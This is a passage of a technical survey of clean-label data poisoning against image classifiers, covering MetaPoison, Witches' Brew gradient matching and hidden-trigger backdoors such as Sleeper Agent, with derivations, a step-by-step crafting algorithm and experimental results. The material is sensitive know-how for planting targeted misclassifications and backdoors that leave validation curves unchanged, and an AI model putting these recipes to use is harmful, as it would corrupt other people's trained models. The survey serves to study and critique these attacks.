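Random batches complicate steps 2 and 3. With 500 poisons among 50,000 images, a batch of 125 contains one or two poisons on average and often none. The program therefore works through a full epoch, in which every image appears once. Whenever a batch contains a poison, the program unrolls the two training steps and stores that poison's update. It applies all the stored updates at the end of the epoch.

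The poisons can work without changing the prediction within the two unrolled steps. Huang and colleagues measured the adversarial loss as a margin, which is negative only when the model assigns the target to the adversarial class. In a run with frog poisons and a plane as the target, the average margin across the surrogates fell from about 9 to about 4 in the first 25 updates, then levelled off without reaching zero. Victims trained on these poisons still misclassified the plane. A victim that trains for 200 epochs trains on each poison 200 times, and the small effects add up.

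The attacker cannot use the surrogates' loss to decide when to stop. In the same run, the effect on victims kept growing up to 200 updates, long after the surrogates' loss had flattened. The main experiments stopped at 60, so more computation might have raised their success rates.

Reinitialization helped modestly. In an ablation, the attack succeeded 60% of the time with it and 51% without. The 24 random starts may already supply much of the variety that the poisons need. A NeurIPS reviewer of Huang and colleagues' paper asked whether the attack's advantage came from the bilevel formulation or simply from the ensemble. An ensemble alone is probably not enough, since Convex Polytope and Bullseye Polytope can also use many surrogates, and feature-based attacks almost always failed against from-scratch training in the CIFAR-10 benchmark. But those attacks were designed around fully trained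 networks, so crafting feature collisions on a staggered, reinitialized ensemble would be a more direct test.

### Why so short a look-ahead?

Huang and colleagues give two reasons for keeping $K$ small: the error from leaving out the rest of training shrinks rapidly as $K$ grows, and a short look-ahead may act as regularization, which limits overfitting.

The claim about the error comes from *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization* (Shaban, Cheng and colleagues, 2018), which analyses a procedure that runs the inner optimization for many steps but backpropagates through only the last $K$. If the inner loss is strongly convex around those last steps, meaning it curves upward by at least a fixed amount in every direction, the gap between the truncated and the full hypergradient shrinks exponentially as $K$ grows.

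Even where the theorem holds, two steps can leave out most of the hypergradient. Take again the one-parameter model whose solution is the mean of $N$ points. Moving one point by a unit moves the final solution by $1/N$, but after $K$ gradient steps it has moved the parameter by only

$$\frac{1}{N}\Big(1-(1-\alpha)^K\Big).$$

At a learning rate of 0.1, unrolling two steps gives 19% of the full response, and unrolling twenty gives 88%. The shortfall is unimportant in this model, because the hypergradient has the right sign and a larger crafting rate compensates for its small size. With many parameters, the missing share differs between directions and is greatest where the loss is flattest, so the truncated hypergradient can point the wrong way as well as being too small.

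The theorem's main condition is doubtful for a deep network. Shaban and colleagues checked it on a network that learned to recognize handwritten characters from one example each. They saw the error fall exponentially with $K$ only when they penalized parameters for straying from a set of central values. MetaPoison's surrogates trained without weight decay, the usual penalty of this kind, and most were far from any minimum when the two steps began. The theory makes a short unroll plausible but does not establish that two steps are accurate here.

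The evidence for regularization is an experiment by Franceschi, Frasconi and colleagues (2018), in *Bilevel Programming for Hyperparameter Optimization and Meta-Learning*. They learned a linear map of image features for 100 classes of handwritten characters, with three training and three validation images per class, and could compute the exact inner solution. Stopping the inner optimization early gave better accuracy on new images than running it until it closely approximated that solution. The longer runs overfitted the outer objective, which was the error on the small validation set. A poisoner overfits the outer objective when the poisons work on the surrogates but fail on the victim.

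Later work supports the general point. In *Stability and Generalization of Bilevel Programming in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2021), Bao, Wu and colleagues derived a bound that explains such overfitting and proved that regularization at both levels can reduce it. *On Stability and Generalization of Bilevel Optimization Problem* (2022) reports an experiment that learned a weight for each of 2,000 training examples, in which test loss was higher with eight inner steps than with fewer.

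A short look-ahead can also bias the outer optimization. In *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) used unrolled training to choose learning rates, and the chosen rates were too small by several orders of magnitude, even with a look-ahead of 100 steps. Poison pixels are a different kind of variable and may not have the same bias, but the result shows that progress over a few steps doesn't always predict progress over a whole run.

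The most direct evidence for $K = 2$ is the ablation by Huang and colleagues. One step produced clearly weaker poisons, anything from two to nine steps worked about equally well, and twelve worked slightly better. They recommend two because it is the cheapest setting that performs well, provided the ensemble and the reinitialization are in place. The ablation gives no sign of the harm from longer unrolls that the regularization argument would predict, although twelve steps may be too few for it to appear. (One NeurIPS reviewer had understood that longer unrolls lowered the success rate, and called this counter-intuitive.)

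### The perturbation

Each poison combines two changes to its original image $x$:

$$x_p = f_g(x) + \delta.$$

The first, $f_g$, maps each colour in the image to a nearby one, so that all pixels of a given shade of brown, for example, shift together to a slightly different brown. This coordinated shift is harder to notice than independent changes of the same size. Huang and colleagues took the method, ReColorAdv, from work on evasion attacks and tightened its bound on the colour shift from 0.06 to 0.04 in the LUV colour space. The second, $\delta$, is the usual pixel-by-pixel perturbation, with $\varepsilon = 8$. The attacker optimizes $\delta$ and the parameters $g$ of the colour map together.

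The two changes add up, so a pixel can move by more than 8 units. This makes MetaPoison's default bound somewhat looser than the bound in later attacks that use $\varepsilon = 8$ alone. In a test on one target bird with a 1% budget, a much smaller perturbation ($\varepsilon = 2$ and a colour bound of 0.02) still had a noticeable effect.

### Against Poison Frogs on a pretrained network

Huang and colleagues first compared MetaPoison with feature collision under conditions that suited feature collision. As in the experiment by Shafahi and colleagues, the victim started from pretrained weights that the attacker knew and fine-tuned the whole network on CIFAR-10. Huang and colleagues used the same two pairs of classes (dog poisons against a target bird, and frog poisons against a target plane) and, like the original attack, blended the target into every poison at 30% opacity. They also switched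 off the colour map.

MetaPoison reached a 100% success rate with about 25 poisons among the 50,000 training images, a budget of 0.05%. Shafahi and colleagues had needed 50 poisons for success rates of 53% to 70%. Because of the blending, both attacks far exceeded the $\varepsilon = 8$ limit in this comparison. One NeurIPS reviewer of the MetaPoison paper asked for a comparison with Convex Polytope, which was already available.

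### Victims trained from scratch

The main experiments used the grey-box setting, in which the victims had the same architecture and training settings as the surrogates but different random seeds. For each pair of classes, Huang and colleagues took the first ten test images of the target class, made a set of poisons for each image, and trained six victims per set, so each success rate comes from 60 victims. They tested a six-layer convolutional network, VGG13 and ResNet20.

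With 1% of the training set poisoned, success rates ranged from 40% to 90% depending on the architecture and the pair of classes. The rate was 72% for ResNet20 with dog poisons and bird targets. Rates fell most steeply between budgets of 1% and 0.1%, but some attacks worked with 0.01% of the data, or five images, and a single altered dog image occasionally changed ResNet20's prediction. The poisons barely affected validation accuracy, except for a small drop at a budget of 10%.

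Another experiment tracked one target bird image through the training of 72 ResNet20 victims at each of three budgets. The margins started out alike, but in clean models the margin rose to about 12 in favour of other classes, while with 5% of the data poisoned it fell to about −6. At 0.5% it stayed near zero, where the victim's random seed could decide the outcome. The training and validation curves looked the same at all three budgets, so someone monitoring only those curves would not notice the poisoning.

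The attacker has to optimize more images than the 1% budget suggests. Huang and colleagues made poisons out of all 5,000 training images of dogs, then used subsets of them for the smaller budgets. For one target bird, they compared 500 poisons drawn from the full 5,000 with 500 optimized as a separate set, and the subset worked better. They suggest that the extra variables make the optimization easier. The larger set also puts ten times as many poisons in each batch, which could give the two-step look-ahead a clearer signal. Whatever the reason, the poisons still work if the victim collects only some of them, which matters because an attacker who posts images on the web can't ensure that the victim collects them all.

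Attack success dropped unexpectedly when the poison budget exceeded 5%. Huang and colleagues suspect that very large poison sets overfit the surrogates' training runs.

Success rates varied widely with the target when frog poisons attacked each of 20 planes in turn, but repeating the optimization with new random seeds made almost no difference. Six sets of poisons for one bird produced nearly identical spreads of results, each measured across 300 victims. To check their choice of classes, Huang and colleagues also tried all 100 class pairs, using a tenth of the data and a 10% budget, and found that their two main pairs were about average.

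The victims were trained with a basic recipe, without augmentation or weight decay, and the ResNet20 models in the 72-victim experiment reached only about 80% validation accuracy. The attack was weaker under other training settings but still worked, and it transferred, less reliably, to other architectures and to Google's Cloud AutoML service. The bigger limits on its use are that the attacker must choose the exact target image in advance and must know the entire training set. One NeurIPS reviewer thought the second requirement was unrealistic.

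### How the poisons move the target

Huang and colleagues looked for a mechanism by making a two-dimensional plot of the features from the layer before the classifier. The horizontal axis runs through the centres of the two classes, and the vertical axis follows the component of the classifier's weight vector perpendicular to that line.

In a two-dimensional plot of the features from a successful fine-tuning attack with five poisons, the poisons did not overlap the target or even lie within the target's class. Points that are apart in the plot must also be apart in the full feature space (though the reverse is not always true), so this attack did not rely on a feature collision. After fine-tuning, the target had crossed to the poisons' side of the decision boundary.

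The plots of a from-scratch attack with 50 poisons show the target moving gradually from its own class into the poisons' class. The two classes were mixed together at first, and the target drifted across as training separated them. The poisons stayed on the side of their class nearest to the target's class. Plots of each layer of the finished network show the poisons among images of the target's class in the earlier layers. They joined their own class, together with the target, only in the last convolutional layer.

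Huang and colleagues conclude that the poisons take on features so similar to the target's that the network cannot separate the two. If they are right, MetaPoison still relies on a resemblance between poison and target, as feature collision does, but its optimizer finds one that lasts through training. The plots come from individual successful attacks, so they don't show how often this happens.

### Other goals

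A feature collision can only make the model assign the poisons' label to the target. MetaPoison optimizes the adversarial loss directly, so the attacker can draw poisons from any class and choose a different loss. Huang and colleagues demonstrated two alternatives.

In self-concealment, the poisons come from the target's own class and the attacker wants the model to give the target any other label. Someone might submit altered photographs of themselves as reference images for a face recognition system, for instance, so that it later fails to recognize them in one particular picture. The attacker minimizes

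$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = -\log\big[1 - p_{\theta(\Delta)}(x^t, y^t)\big],$$

where $p_{\theta(\Delta)}(x^t, y^t)$ is the probability that the trained model gives the target its true class $y^t$. With a 10% budget and 20 victims for each class, the models misclassified the target in 100% of cases for birds and 95% for planes. These figures count any wrong label as a success, which is an easier standard than in the main experiments. A 10% budget also covers every training image of the class, so no clean bird remained to teach the model what a bird looks like. That much control would be unusual for birds, but a person may well supply all the reference photographs of their own face.

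In the multi-class scheme, the attacker spreads the poisons evenly over all ten classes, 500 in each, which helps when no single class has enough images. Huang and colleagues again targeted ten birds and tried each of the nine wrong labels as the adversarial class, with 60 victims per label. The adversarial class received the most votes for most labels, and about half of all votes on average. That share is lower than in the best single-class results, even though the attack used ten times the 1% budget.

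## Witches' Brew, which matches gradients for one image

MetaPoison has to unroll training on batches of clean and poisoned images and repeat this on 24 surrogates. *Witches' Brew*, published later in 2020 by Geiping and colleagues, shares several authors with MetaPoison but removes the unrolling. It keeps one trained network fixed and changes the poisons until their training gradient points in the same direction as the gradient the attacker wants the victim to follow.

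### From a training step to an inner product

The idea starts from the attack that the clean-label rule forbids, training on the target image with the adversarial class as its label. The victim would then compute the gradient

$$a = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\big(F(x^t,\theta),\,y^{\text{adv}}\big)$$

along with all the others, and ordinary training would lower the adversarial loss. The victim's update uses only the gradient of an image, so correctly labelled images that produce a similar gradient should have a similar effect.

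Let $g$ be the gradient of the victim's training loss. To first order, one step with learning rate $\alpha$ changes the adversarial loss by

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta-\alpha g) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta) \;\approx\; -\alpha\,\langle a, g\rangle .$$

The loss falls if the inner product is positive, meaning the two gradients are less than 90 degrees apart. The attacker can't change the clean images' contribution to $g$, so the attacker can ignore it here and maximize the inner product of $a$ with the poisons' gradient alone.

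This is nearly the same as unrolling a single step. A one-step version of MetaPoison would evaluate the adversarial gradient after the step, while the inner product uses its value before the step. Geiping and colleagues also normalize the inner product by the lengths of both gradients, which gives the objective

$$\mathcal{B}(\Delta,\theta) = 1 - \frac{\langle a, p\rangle}{\|a\|\,\|p\|}, \qquad p = \sum_{i=1}^{P} \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta),\,y_i\big).$$

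The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the gradients. $\mathcal{B}$ is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are perpendicular and 2 when they are opposed. The surrogate's weights and the target image are fixed, so $a$ stays constant during the optimization and only $p$ depends on the pixels. Writing $\hat a$ and $\hat p$ for the two gradients scaled to length 1, and $\gamma$ for the angle between them, the derivative is

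$$\nabla_\Delta \mathcal{B} = -\frac{1}{\|p\|}\left(\frac{\partial p}{\partial \Delta}\right)^{\!\top}\big(\hat a - \cos\gamma\;\hat p\big).$$

The vector in brackets is the part of the target's direction that the poisons do not yet supply. The matrix $\partial p/\partial\Delta$ is the mixed second derivative from the earlier attacks. The expression no longer includes the Hessian factor that described the effect of a further training step, so it does not account for what later training does to the change.

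### Why only the direction counts

If the average poison gradient equalled $a$ at every set of parameters the victim passed through, training on the poisons would have the same effect as training on the mislabelled target. Geiping and colleagues judged this infeasible because gradient lengths vary so much during training, so they match only the gradients' direction.

The gradients already differ in length at the start of the optimization. A trained surrogate is confident that the target does not belong to the adversarial class, so $a$ is long. The same surrogate classifies the poisons correctly, and their gradients are short. An attacker who maximized the raw inner product could make progress by making the poisons harder to classify, which lengthens their gradients. The victim would undo some of this as it learned the poisons. The cosine does not depend on length, so the optimizer has to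 change the direction of the poison gradient.

In an ablation on ResNet-18, replacing the cosine with the squared Euclidean distance between the gradients lowered the success rate from 91.25% to 61.25%. Geiping and colleagues also varied the width of ResNet-18, which normally starts with 64 filters, and found that the Euclidean distance produced the stronger attack below a width of 16, while the cosine did better on wider networks. They suggest that the cosine can benefit from the extra capacity of a wide network, but nobody has derived the reversal from the objective.

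### The algorithm

The attack needs a network that someone has already trained on clean data, and runs as follows:

1. Choose $P$ training images of the adversarial class and give each a random starting perturbation within $\varepsilon$.
2. Crop, shift and flip the poisons at random, as the victim's augmentation will, and compute their summed gradient $p$ and the loss $\mathcal{B}$.
3. Backpropagate $\mathcal{B}$ to the pixels and take a step of signed Adam, which uses only the sign of each entry in Adam's update, so every pixel value moves by the same amount.
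4. Bring any perturbation that exceeds $\varepsilon$ back to the bound.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the poisons have had 250 updates.
6. Repeat the whole optimization from eight random starting perturbations and keep the set of poisons with the lowest $\mathcal{B}$.

With 50 updates instead of 250, the success rate fell to 40%. Training the surrogate for 20 epochs was enough for the attack to work well with $\varepsilon = 16$, but with $\varepsilon = 8$ the attack kept improving with more surrogate training.

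Unlike MetaPoison, the attack doesn't need the victim's clean images, only the poisons and the surrogate's weights. (Somebody must still have trained the surrogate on similar data.)

Witches' Brew uses a single surrogate and does not look ahead even one full step. Its success is surprising because MetaPoison did worse with either a single surrogate or a one-step look-ahead. The two methods also differ in normalization, number of updates, restarts and augmentation, and Witches' Brew keeps the surrogate fixed while the attacker optimizes the poisons. Ablations show that the cosine and the number of updates both contribute, but no experiment changes MetaPoison into Witches' Brew one component at a time.

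### An example with two pixels

In logistic regression, the gradients are simple enough to compute by hand. Take a classifier with weights $w = (1,-1)$ and no bias, which assigns an input $x$ to the adversarial class when its score $w\cdot x$ is positive. For an input labelled with that class, the cross-entropy gradient is

$$\nabla_w \mathcal{L} = -\big(1-\sigma(w\cdot x)\big)\,x, \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}.$$

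The gradient is a negative multiple of the input, so for two inputs with the same label, the cosine between their gradients equals the cosine between the inputs.

The target, $(0.2, 1.0)$, has a score of $-0.80$, so the classifier correctly puts it in the other class. The attacker has a genuine example of the adversarial class at $(1.0, 0.2)$ and may change each coordinate by up to 0.3. The attacker does best by turning the input as far as possible towards the target, which gives $(0.7, 0.5)$. The last column shows the target's score after one gradient step on that input alone, with a learning rate of 1.

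| Training input | Its own score | Cosine with target | Factor $1-\sigma$ | Target's new score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base $(1.0, 0.2)$ | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.31 | −0.68 |
| Poison $(0.7, 0.5)$ | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.45 | −0.51 |

The poison still has a positive score, so the classifier assigns it the class it is labeled with. But one training step on it raises the target's score by 0.29, against 0.12 for the unaltered base. Part of this gain comes from a larger inner product with the target, 0.64 instead of 0.40. The rest comes from the factor $1-\sigma$, which is larger because the classifier is less confident about the poison. The objective does not reward this second gain, which shrinks as the factor falls from 0.45 to 0.26 over four steps on the poison. Even so, the fourth step takes the target's score to 0.09 and changes its class. Four steps on the base would leave it at $-0.43$. A real victim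 also trains on clean examples, which would lower the score again.

In this model, matching gradients means matching inputs. If the inputs are features from a frozen network, gradient matching becomes a form of feature collision that compares the directions of the feature vectors but not the distances between them. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) make the reverse connection in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, where an attack that makes a poison's features more like the target's also aligns their gradients in the last layer.

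With more than two classes, the last layer's gradient contains the model's errors as well as the features. For an image with features $\phi$, predicted probabilities $q$ and label $y$, the gradient is the matrix $(q-e_y)\phi^\top$, where $e_y$ has a 1 for the labelled class and zeros elsewhere. The cosine between a poison's gradient and the target's is then a product:

$$\cos\big(q-e_y,\;q^t-e_y\big)\;\cdot\;\cos\big(\phi,\;\phi^t\big),$$

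with $y = y^{\text{adv}}$ for both images. The second factor compares their features. The first is high when the model's remaining doubt about the poison favours the target's true class. If the target is a plane and the poison a frog, the best poison in this layer is a frog that has the features of a plane and that the model would mistake for a plane if it mistook it for anything.

Gradient matching also applies to all the other layers, which is its main difference from feature collision. In the experiment by Shafahi and colleagues, retraining the early layers undid the collision between frog and plane. The gradient $a$ has entries for those layers, which describe how the filters would change if the plane were labeled "frog". Poisons that match these entries push the filters in a direction that helps the attacker, at least at the surrogate's weights.

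In earlier work on recovering private images from shared gradients, Geiping and others had shown that matching a gradient's direction can reconstruct the image that produced it. Without the perturbation bound, a single poison could therefore become a copy of the target with the wrong label, which the clean-label setting forbids.

### Does alignment make the attack succeed?

Geiping and colleagues support the method with a convergence result, which they adapt from a classical theorem by Zoutendijk on gradient descent. It concerns the whole of the victim's training. At step $k$, let $a_k$ be the adversarial gradient, $g_k$ the gradient of the full training loss and $\gamma_k$ the angle between them. Assume that the adversarial gradient is Lipschitz continuous with constant $L$, meaning that it changes by at most $L$ times the distance the parameters move. Then a step of size $\alpha_k$ gives

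$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta_{k+1}) \le \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta_k) - \alpha_k\|a_k\|\|g_k\|\cos\gamma_k + \alpha_k^2 L\,\|g_k\|^2 .$$

The middle term is the first-order gain. The last term limits the damage from overshooting. (Half of it would be enough.) The gain is larger, and the adversarial loss falls, whenever

$$\alpha_k L < \cos\gamma_k\,\frac{\|a_k\|}{\|g_k\|}.$$

The published proof reaches the same condition, but the proposition inverts the ratio, putting the training gradient in the numerator. *Analysis of Data Security Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning* (Fowl, 2022), a co-author's thesis, repeats the mismatch.

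A model with one parameter shows that the derived condition is the right one. Let the adversarial loss be $\theta^2/2$, so that $L=1$, and the training loss $(\theta+9)^2/2$. At $\theta=1$ the gradients are 1 and 10, so they point the same way. The printed condition allows any step size below 10, up to a safety factor $\beta<1$. But a step size of 1 moves the parameter to $-9$, the minimum of the training loss, and raises the adversarial loss from 0.5 to 40.5. The derived condition allows only step sizes below 0.1. A step size of 0.09 moves the parameter to 0.1 and lowers the adversarial loss to 0.005. A larger training gradient makes overshooting more likely, so the limit on the step size must shrink as that gradient grows.

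The proposition also claims that if the gradients stay aligned, with $\cos\gamma_k$ above some positive constant from some step onwards, then $\|a_k\|$ tends to zero. This does not follow even with the corrected ratio. With the safety factor, each step lowers the adversarial loss by at least $(1-\beta)\,\alpha_k\|a_k\|\|g_k\|\cos\gamma_k$. The loss is bounded below, so these amounts must tend to zero, but they may do so because the *training* gradient vanishes.

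A one-parameter example again shows this. The adversarial loss is still $\theta^2/2$, but the training loss is now $(\theta-1)^2/2$, and training starts at $\theta = 2$ with a step size of 0.5. The gradients agree in direction at every step, and the derived condition always holds. But the parameter moves through 1.5 and 1.25 towards 1, where training stops and the adversarial gradient is still 1. The published proof misses this case because it assumes the victim always takes the largest permitted step. The claim would hold if every step were at least some fixed fraction of that maximum, but a victim who is about to finish training has no reason to take such steps.

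For a single target image, a vanishing gradient would be a strong result, although it is usually a weak one because a loss can be flat without being low. The last layer of a standard classifier has a bias for each class, and the gradient with respect to these biases is $q^t - e_{y^{\text{adv}}}$, which is zero only if the model gives the adversarial class a probability of 1. If the proposition's conclusion held in practice, every attack would end in near-certain misclassification, so when an attack fails, at least one of the assumptions must be false.

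The assumption about alignment is the most demanding, as Geiping and colleagues acknowledge. They optimize alignment at one set of weights, but the proposition requires it at nearly all the weights the victim passes through. The proposition also uses the symbol $\mathcal{B}$ differently from the objective. In the objective, $\mathcal{B}$ compares the target gradient with the poisons' gradient, but in the proposition it compares the target gradient with the full training gradient, which at a 1% budget comes mostly from clean images. In addition, the proposition covers only plain gradient descent, whereas the victims in the experiments train on random batches with momentum and weight decay. The argument still holds for a single step and explains why aligned poisons help the attacker, but whether the alignment lasts has to be tested by experiment.

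### Alignment measured during training

To find out, Geiping and colleagues trained a clean and a poisoned ResNet-18 and measured the cosine between the adversarial gradient and the gradient of each batch, averaged over every epoch. In the first phase of training, the cosine was positive in both models. It then turned negative in the clean model, so ordinary training was making the target less likely to receive the adversarial class. In the poisoned model it stayed positive. (The paper's caption calls the alignment strictly positive, while Fowl says it is so only after a few epochs.)

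The poisons therefore still work at weights other than those used to optimize them, as the attack requires. The averages are small because many batches contain one poison or none. A positive average over an epoch also doesn't guarantee the proposition's assumption, since the gradients can still be opposed at many steps.

Most of the poisons may contribute very little to this alignment. Yang and colleagues removed different combinations of poisons to find the smallest group that still made an attack succeed. When the victim trained from scratch on gradient-matching poisons, that group was 40 of the 500 images, or 8%. In transfer learning, where only the last layer trains, about 90% of the Bullseye Polytope poisons were needed. Yang and colleagues suggest that a bounded change can bring the high-dimensional gradient of a whole network close to the target's only for base images near a sharp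 region of the loss. Witches' Brew picks its base images at random from the adversarial class, so an attacker who could recognize good ones in advance might need far fewer poisons.

### Four objectives on CIFAR-10

To compare Witches' Brew with earlier attacks, Geiping and colleagues drew ten random targets with random adversarial classes and trained eight new victim models on each set of poisons. The victims were trained with augmentation, momentum, weight decay and a falling learning rate, which is a more realistic recipe than the one in the MetaPoison experiments. The attacks could poison 1% of the training set. The table gives success rates with standard errors.

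| Victim | Gradient matching | Bullseye Polytope | Poison Frogs | MetaPoison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, $\varepsilon = 16$ | 90.00% (±3.87) | 3.75% (±3.56) | 1.25% (±1.19) | 42.50% (±8.33) |
| Six-layer network, $\varepsilon = 32$ | 86.25% (±9.43) | 78.75% (±7.66) | 52.50% (±12.85) | 35.00% (±11.01) |

The first three columns come from the same program, with one surrogate and the same augmentation, and differ only in the objective. On ResNet-18, matching gradients clearly works and matching features does not. On the small network, Bullseye Polytope does nearly as well as gradient matching, and the 7.5-point gap is well within sampling error for ten targets. The bound is also twice as large there, so the table can't separate the effect of depth from that of a looser bound. Bullseye Polytope also normally uses several surrogates, which the single-network setup rules out.

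The comparison with MetaPoison is less controlled. Geiping and colleagues ran MetaPoison's original code with their larger models added, but its settings had been tuned for $\varepsilon = 8$ and a colour shift. On the small network, MetaPoison did worse at $\varepsilon = 32$ than at 16, apparently because it overfitted, so they reported the result from 16. They say the hyperparameters may be the cause.

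Augmentation could account for much of the remaining difference on ResNet-18. When the victim used augmentation but gradient matching did not simulate it, the attack succeeded 32.5% of the time, below MetaPoison's 42.5%. Huang and colleagues had tested MetaPoison mainly on victims without augmentation. The complete Witches' Brew attack beats MetaPoison as published, but the experiment doesn't isolate how much of the advantage comes from the gradient objective.

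A tighter bound roughly halves the success rate. In the benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues, which uses $\varepsilon = 8$ and 100 fixed scenarios, gradient matching with one surrogate succeeded against ResNet-18 in 45% of cases. Yang and colleagues later replicated the 45% independently by retraining victims on the 100 published sets of poisons. At $\varepsilon = 16$, they made 20 sets of their own and measured 90%, the same as the original result. The attack remains a standard test. In 2026, *SAGE* uses it as its example of an attack on training from scratch, with bounds of 8, 16 and 22.

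The poisoned models were hard to distinguish from clean ones by validation accuracy, which was roughly 92%, about 0.1 percentage points below that of clean models.

### Targets that resist

The 90% is an average over easy and hard targets, and Xu and colleagues looked for a way to tell them apart in advance. They trained 100 clean models on CIFAR-10 and recorded how often each test image was classified correctly across all epochs and models. In each class, they then attacked the 50 images classified correctly most often and the 50 classified correctly least often, trying all nine adversarial classes. For the plane class, gradient matching succeeded 47.28% of the time against the first group and 93.83% of the time against the second.

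The attack's success rate on the low group is slightly inflated, since clean models already misclassify many of those images, sometimes as the adversarial class. The measure separates the extremes much better than it ranks ordinary images. Across 200 randomly chosen planes, its correlation with the success rate was only −0.144.

Another of their measures is based on gradient matching. Starting from a clean model, they find the smallest single step along $-a$, the direction that the poisons try to imitate, that makes the model assign the adversarial class to the target. If this step has to be large even with perfect imitation, the attack should be harder. On average, the step was larger for the hardest adversarial class than for the easiest in eight of the ten target classes, with cats and horses as the exceptions.

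Adding more poisons doesn't reliably overcome a target's resistance. For ten of the most reliably classified images, the attack succeeded 63.8% of the time with a poison budget of 1%, 77.5% with 2% and 72.5% with 5%. For ten of the least reliably classified images, it succeeded 70% of the time with a budget of only 0.1%.

Attacking several images at once is also hard. With the budget fixed at 1%, Geiping and colleagues measured a success rate of 90% for one target, 65% for two and about 36% for four. Raising the budget to 4% gave each of the four targets as many poisons as a single target normally gets, but the success rate rose only to 65%.

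A likely reason is that the poisons' summed gradient has only one direction. If the gradients of $k$ targets are perpendicular to each other, no direction can have a cosine above $1/\sqrt{k}$ with all of them. For four targets the limit is 0.5, however many poisons there are. Randomly chosen targets have little in common, so their gradients may well be close to perpendicular. An attacker who wants to affect many inputs needs them to share something, such as a trigger.

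### ImageNet

Gradient matching was the first attack of this kind to succeed on networks trained from scratch on the full ImageNet dataset. The attacker doesn't have to train an ImageNet classifier and can instead use a network downloaded from a public library as the surrogate. Geiping and colleagues estimate that crafting a set of poisons took less than four GPU-hours, while MetaPoison would have needed more than 500 GPU-days.

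Geiping and colleagues again drew ten random pairs for ImageNet, some far apart in meaning. One attack tried to make the model label an otter as a Labrador retriever, and another a burrito as a plunger. With 0.05% of the training set poisoned and $\varepsilon = 8$, the attack succeeded against ResNet-18 80% of the time. They trained one victim per pair instead of eight, so 80% is eight successes in ten runs. They also tested budgets of 0.01% and 0.1%, and four more architectures (ResNet-34, ResNet-50, VGG16 and MobileNet-v2) at 0.1% with $\varepsilon = 16$. In each of these tests the attacker knew the victim's architecture.

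ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a budget of 0.05% of the dataset equals about half the images in an average class. To make the model classify an otter as a Labrador, the attacker therefore has to alter around half of all the Labrador photographs in the training set. The ImageNet experiment shows that the method scales to large images and long training runs, but the attacker alters a much larger share of the adversarial class than the tenth altered in the CIFAR-10 tests.

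To simulate a victim who collects only some of the poisons, Geiping and colleagues removed a random part of the ImageNet training data, both clean and poisoned images, before the victim trained. The attack succeeded in all five runs with half the data removed and in three of five with 70% removed. In a harder version, the surrogate was also trained on only a random part of the data, and the victim drew its own sample. The attack then succeeded in four of five runs with half the data removed and in three of five with 70% removed. Five runs are too few to measure how much the success rate falls as more data is removed, but they show that the attack can work when the surrogate and the victim have trained on different samples.

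## Sleeper Agent, which extends gradient matching to backdoors

When Witches' Brew attacked four target images instead of one, its success rate fell from 90% to about 36%. A backdoor has to work on a whole class of images, most of which the attacker has never seen. Sleeper Agent, which Souri and colleagues first released in 2021, adapts gradient matching to this task. The images to be misclassified share a trigger, and the attacker chooses more carefully which images to poison and retrains the surrogate during the optimization. The trigger never appears in the training data, and Souri and colleagues present the method as the first such "hidden-trigger" backdoor that works on networks trained from scratch.

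### Why a backdoor is harder than one target image

For a single target, the poisons have to imitate one gradient. For a backdoor they have to imitate an average,

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_j+p,\theta),\,y^{\text{adv}}\big),$$

where $x_1,\dots,x_K$ are training images of the source class and $x_j+p$ is image $j$ with the trigger pasted on.

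An average can be a poor guide to its members. Suppose the $K$ gradients have equal length and any two of them have cosine $c$. Then the cosine between the average and each member is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(K-1)\,c}{K}},$$

and no other direction does better for all of them at once. If the gradients are perpendicular, this is the limit of $1/\sqrt{K}$ that applied to several unrelated targets, or about 0.03 for a thousand images. But if $c$ is 0.25, the cosine stays at 0.5 or above however many images the attacker adds. A backdoor is therefore possible only if the gradients of triggered images have enough in common.

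Part of the gradient direction that the triggered images share has nothing to do with the trigger. If the source class is "dog" and the adversarial class is "cat", every triggered image still shows a dog, so part of that direction would make the model classify any dog as a cat. The attacker's objective has no term to prevent this. The victim's own training mostly prevents it, because the clean dog images keep training the model to label ordinary dogs correctly. The model can fit those images and still lower the adversarial loss only if it responds to the trigger. That response must also generalize to new dogs, with the patch in places the attacker did not try.

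### The Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attack

Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, had already kept the trigger out of the training data by using feature collision. They start from a base image $b$ of the adversarial class and a source image with the trigger pasted on, $\tilde s$, and solve

$$\min_z \; \|f(z)-f(\tilde s)\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|z-b\|_\infty \le \varepsilon,$$

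where $f$ gives the features of a pretrained network. The poison $z$ looks like an ordinary cat, but its features are those of a dog with a patch. This is the Poison Frogs idea with a triggered image in place of the target and a hard bound in place of the penalty.

One such poison would cover one dog and one patch position. To cover more, Saha and colleagues optimize a group of poisons together. At each iteration they draw new source images, paste the trigger at random positions, and pair every poison with a different triggered image that is close to it in feature space. They then move each poison one step towards its paired image. Drawing new images each time keeps the poisons from fitting particular images, and the one-to-one pairing spreads them across the cluster of triggered dog images.

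In the main experiments, the victim downloads AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, and trains only its last layer to tell two ImageNet classes apart. The attacker knows the downloaded weights. With $\varepsilon = 16$ and 100 poisons added to 800 clean images of the adversarial class, the poisoned model correctly classified 43.7% of triggered source images, against 98.7% for a clean model, and 98.2% of clean images. The trigger covered less than 2% of each image. These figures are averages over ten random pairs of classes. On ten hand-picked pairs, accuracy on triggered source images was almost the same, at 42.8%. These results don't fit Souri and colleagues' description of the method as effective only on hand-picked pairs.

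More classes made the attack harder. It succeeded 69.3% of the time on a 20-class problem, and 36% of the time with 400 poisons when the victim trained the last layer of a 1,000-class ImageNet classifier.

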